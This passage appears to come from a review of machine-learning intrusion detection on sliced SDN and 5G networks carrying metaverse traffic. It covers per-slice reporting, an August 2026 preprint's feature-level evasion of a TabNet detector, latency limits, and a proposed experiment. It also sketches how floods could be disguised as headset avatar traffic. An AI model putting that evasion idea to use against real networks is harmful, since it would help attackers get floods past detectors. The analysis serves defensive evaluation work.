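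AME-GAN is a method for building a detector, not an evasion attack as its name might suggest. Its generator produces extra examples of rare attacks to train the detector, and an automated search looks for a detector design that is both accurate and fast. The gap between its scores is probably due in large part to how Xu and Cao tested it. NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15 come with separate test sets, and accuracy on those was below 80%. CIC-IDS2017 has none, so Xu and Cao picked 1% of its records at random for testing and trained on the other 99%. Many test records would then have had near-copies in the training data. The lower scores are likely a better guide to how the detector would handle unfamiliar traffic.

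Some researchers in this field have studied other kinds of adversarial attacks. The experiments that Nkoro and colleagues describe include reconstructing private images from a model and poisoning a detector that several parties train together. Neither experiment tests whether an attacker can disguise malicious traffic.

### How an overall score hides a weak slice

If a network has several slices, a good overall score can coexist with a complete failure in one of them. Suppose a broadband slice carries 950 malicious flows and a low-delay slice carries 50. The detector catches 98% in each. An attacker then finds a disguise that works only in the low-delay slice:

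| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Caught in the broadband slice | 931 of 950 (98%) | 931 of 950 (98%) |
| Caught in the low-delay slice | 49 of 50 (98%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Detection rate over all flows | 98% | 93.6% |
| Average of the two slices | 98% | 54% |

The overall rate falls by less than five points, even though the low-delay slice loses nearly all its protection. Averaging the slices' rates with equal weight reveals the failure, but it also gives each of the 50 flows in the small slice 19 times the weight of a flow in the large one, so chance affects the average more. Reporting each slice separately avoids both problems.

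An August 2026 preprint applied this idea to a detector trained on CICIoT2023. The overall F1 score on unaltered traffic was 0.928. The scores for the three slices were 0.981 for broadband, 0.956 for low-delay and 0.483 for devices, and their plain average is:

(0.981 + 0.956 + 0.483) / 3 ≈ 0.807

The difference of 0.121 comes from the device slice, where the detector did badly before anyone attacked it.

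The researchers took this traffic from an existing dataset and assigned its attacks to slices by type. None of it had crossed a 5G slice. The broadband slice got floods from many sources. The low-delay slice got traffic interception, DNS spoofing (false answers about a domain name's address) and floods from a single source, and the device slice got botnet traffic, scans and break-ins. The result therefore shows which types of attack the detector handles badly, but not how well it would protect a real slice, where several types could occur together.

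Even a good score for a whole slice can hide a failure to detect one type of attack. In the full test set, the detector misclassified all 4,570 DNS spoofing records. These records belong to the low-delay slice, which still scored well because about 94% of it is single-source floods, most of which the detector recognised.

The preprint also tested evasion against a detector called TabNet, a neural network that weights features differently for each record. Of the 46 features, the attack took the five that TabNet weighted most heavily and changed about four of them by a small fraction of their normal spread. Accuracy fell by 50.2 percentage points, to 46.9%. In the low-delay slice, it fell from 93.2% to 2.1%.

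The researchers interpret this as an almost total failure to detect attacks in the low-delay slice, but the detector may still have flagged many of them. It chooses among 34 labels, and the dataset labels a flood from one source differently from the same kind of flood from many. If altering a single-source UDP flood made the detector label it as a multi-source one, accuracy would fall but the detector would still raise an alarm. The preprint does not report how many altered attacks the detector labelled benign, so the evasion rate in this slice could be anywhere from very low to nearly 98%.

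The attack also edited features instead of packets. Three of the five features it could change indicate whether traffic uses TCP, UDP or the email protocol SMTP, so an attacker cannot adjust them by a small fraction. The researchers acknowledge that their altered records may not be possible in real traffic.

The collapse in accuracy was partly specific to TabNet. Under the fast gradient method, a random forest kept 48% of its original accuracy in the low-delay slice and an ordinary neural network kept 51%, while TabNet kept about 2%. The random forest did slightly worse in the broadband slice than in the low-delay one, so there is little reason to think low-delay traffic is inherently easier to disguise.

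### What immersive traffic would change

Most of the risk would be the same on any SDN. A flood that evades the detector could fill flow tables or overload the controller regardless of what other traffic the network carries. Nkoro and colleagues describe denial-of-service attacks on STEPN, a metaverse app that pays people to exercise, which led to hours of server shutdowns. This is evidence that attackers target metaverse services, but not that they had to evade a learned detector.

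Delay limits could affect the choice of detector if every packet must pass through it. A detector that receives copies of packets adds no delay to the traffic, but the separate appliances in Singh and colleagues' survey added between 1 and more than 10 milliseconds. That might be acceptable for social virtual reality, which has a limit of 30 to 50 milliseconds, but it would use up the whole allowance for touch feedback. An operator might then choose a simple model inside the switch, which takes less than a microsecond but may be easier to evade because it is simple.

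Nkoro and colleagues describe one such detector, a random forest that Bütün and colleagues ran on a programmable switch. It used 5% of the switch's resources and was 99% accurate. Increasing the maximum depth of its trees from 5 to 10 improved the F1 score by only 1% and required about 15% more clock cycles. On this evidence, a tight delay limit need not reduce accuracy much on ordinary attacks, but its effect on altered attacks is unknown.

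The detector also needs time to collect packets. If it needs about eight, as one of Pekar and Jozsa's models does, and an avatar sends 30 to 90 updates a second, it has to wait 78 to 233 milliseconds after the first packet. Holding the packets until the detector classifies them would exceed the delay limit for social virtual reality. Letting them through would keep the session smooth but give an attacker that much time before the traffic could be blocked.

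Normal traffic would look different too, and this could matter more than the delay. A headset that continuously sends 30 to 90 small packets a second resembles the 33-packet-per-second floods in the HLD-DDoSDN dataset. A detector trained on such data might therefore block ordinary headset users. If the operator raised the alarm threshold to prevent this, the detector would be more likely to miss real floods.

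An attacker could exploit the same resemblance. If 1,000 compromised devices each sent 90 packets a second, with each packet the size of an avatar update, the target would receive 90,000 packets a second, but each flow would look much like a headset's. This would work for a UDP flood but not for a SYN flood, which has to use TCP. However, movement data are so regular that a detector trained on them might notice small irregularities that it would miss in web traffic. Nobody has published the measurements needed to tell which effect is larger.

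Users would probably notice some failures sooner. *MuMeNet* cites experiments in which even modest delays or packet losses caused lag and dizziness in virtual reality. An overloaded controller might affect people already in a session less than people trying to join. Switches already have the forwarding rules for an established session, and the constant stream of updates keeps those rules from expiring for lack of use. The rules could still expire if the switch gives every rule a fixed lifetime.

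### An experiment that would test the inference

Testing whether metaverse traffic changes the risk would require a comparison with ordinary traffic on the same network. A suitable experiment could work as follows:

1. Build an SDN with physical switches and separate slices for video, movement data and sensors. Record people using headsets for several days, in groups of different sizes. On other days, record web browsing and video calls.
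2. Train one copy of a detector on each kind of normal traffic, with the same attacks in both training sets. Keep whole days and some headsets out of training, and set both copies to the same false positive rate.
3. Send SYN floods, UDP floods and slow floods aimed at the flow table, first unaltered and then with changes to their packet rate, size and timing. The attacker should send actual packets and learn only whether they arrive.
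4. Measure the evasion rate in each slice, together with the delay that users experience, the number of sessions that fail, the space left in the flow tables and the number of innocent users blocked.

Measuring harm as well as evasion would show whether a disguised flood still does damage, which most evasion experiments leave open. The number of attacks matters too. To estimate an evasion rate near 50% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the researchers would need about 385 independent attacks in each slice:

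1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384.2

Thousands of flows from one run of a flooding tool would not count as independent, because they are nearly identical.

If evasion rates and harm were about the same for both kinds of traffic, operators of metaverse networks could rely on general SDN research. If evasion were much more common alongside headset traffic, the researchers could retrain the detector on a mixture of both kinds. Less evasion after retraining would suggest that the detector had not seen enough headset traffic. If evasion stayed high, the likelier explanation would be that the detector's features make it hard to tell floods from avatar updates.
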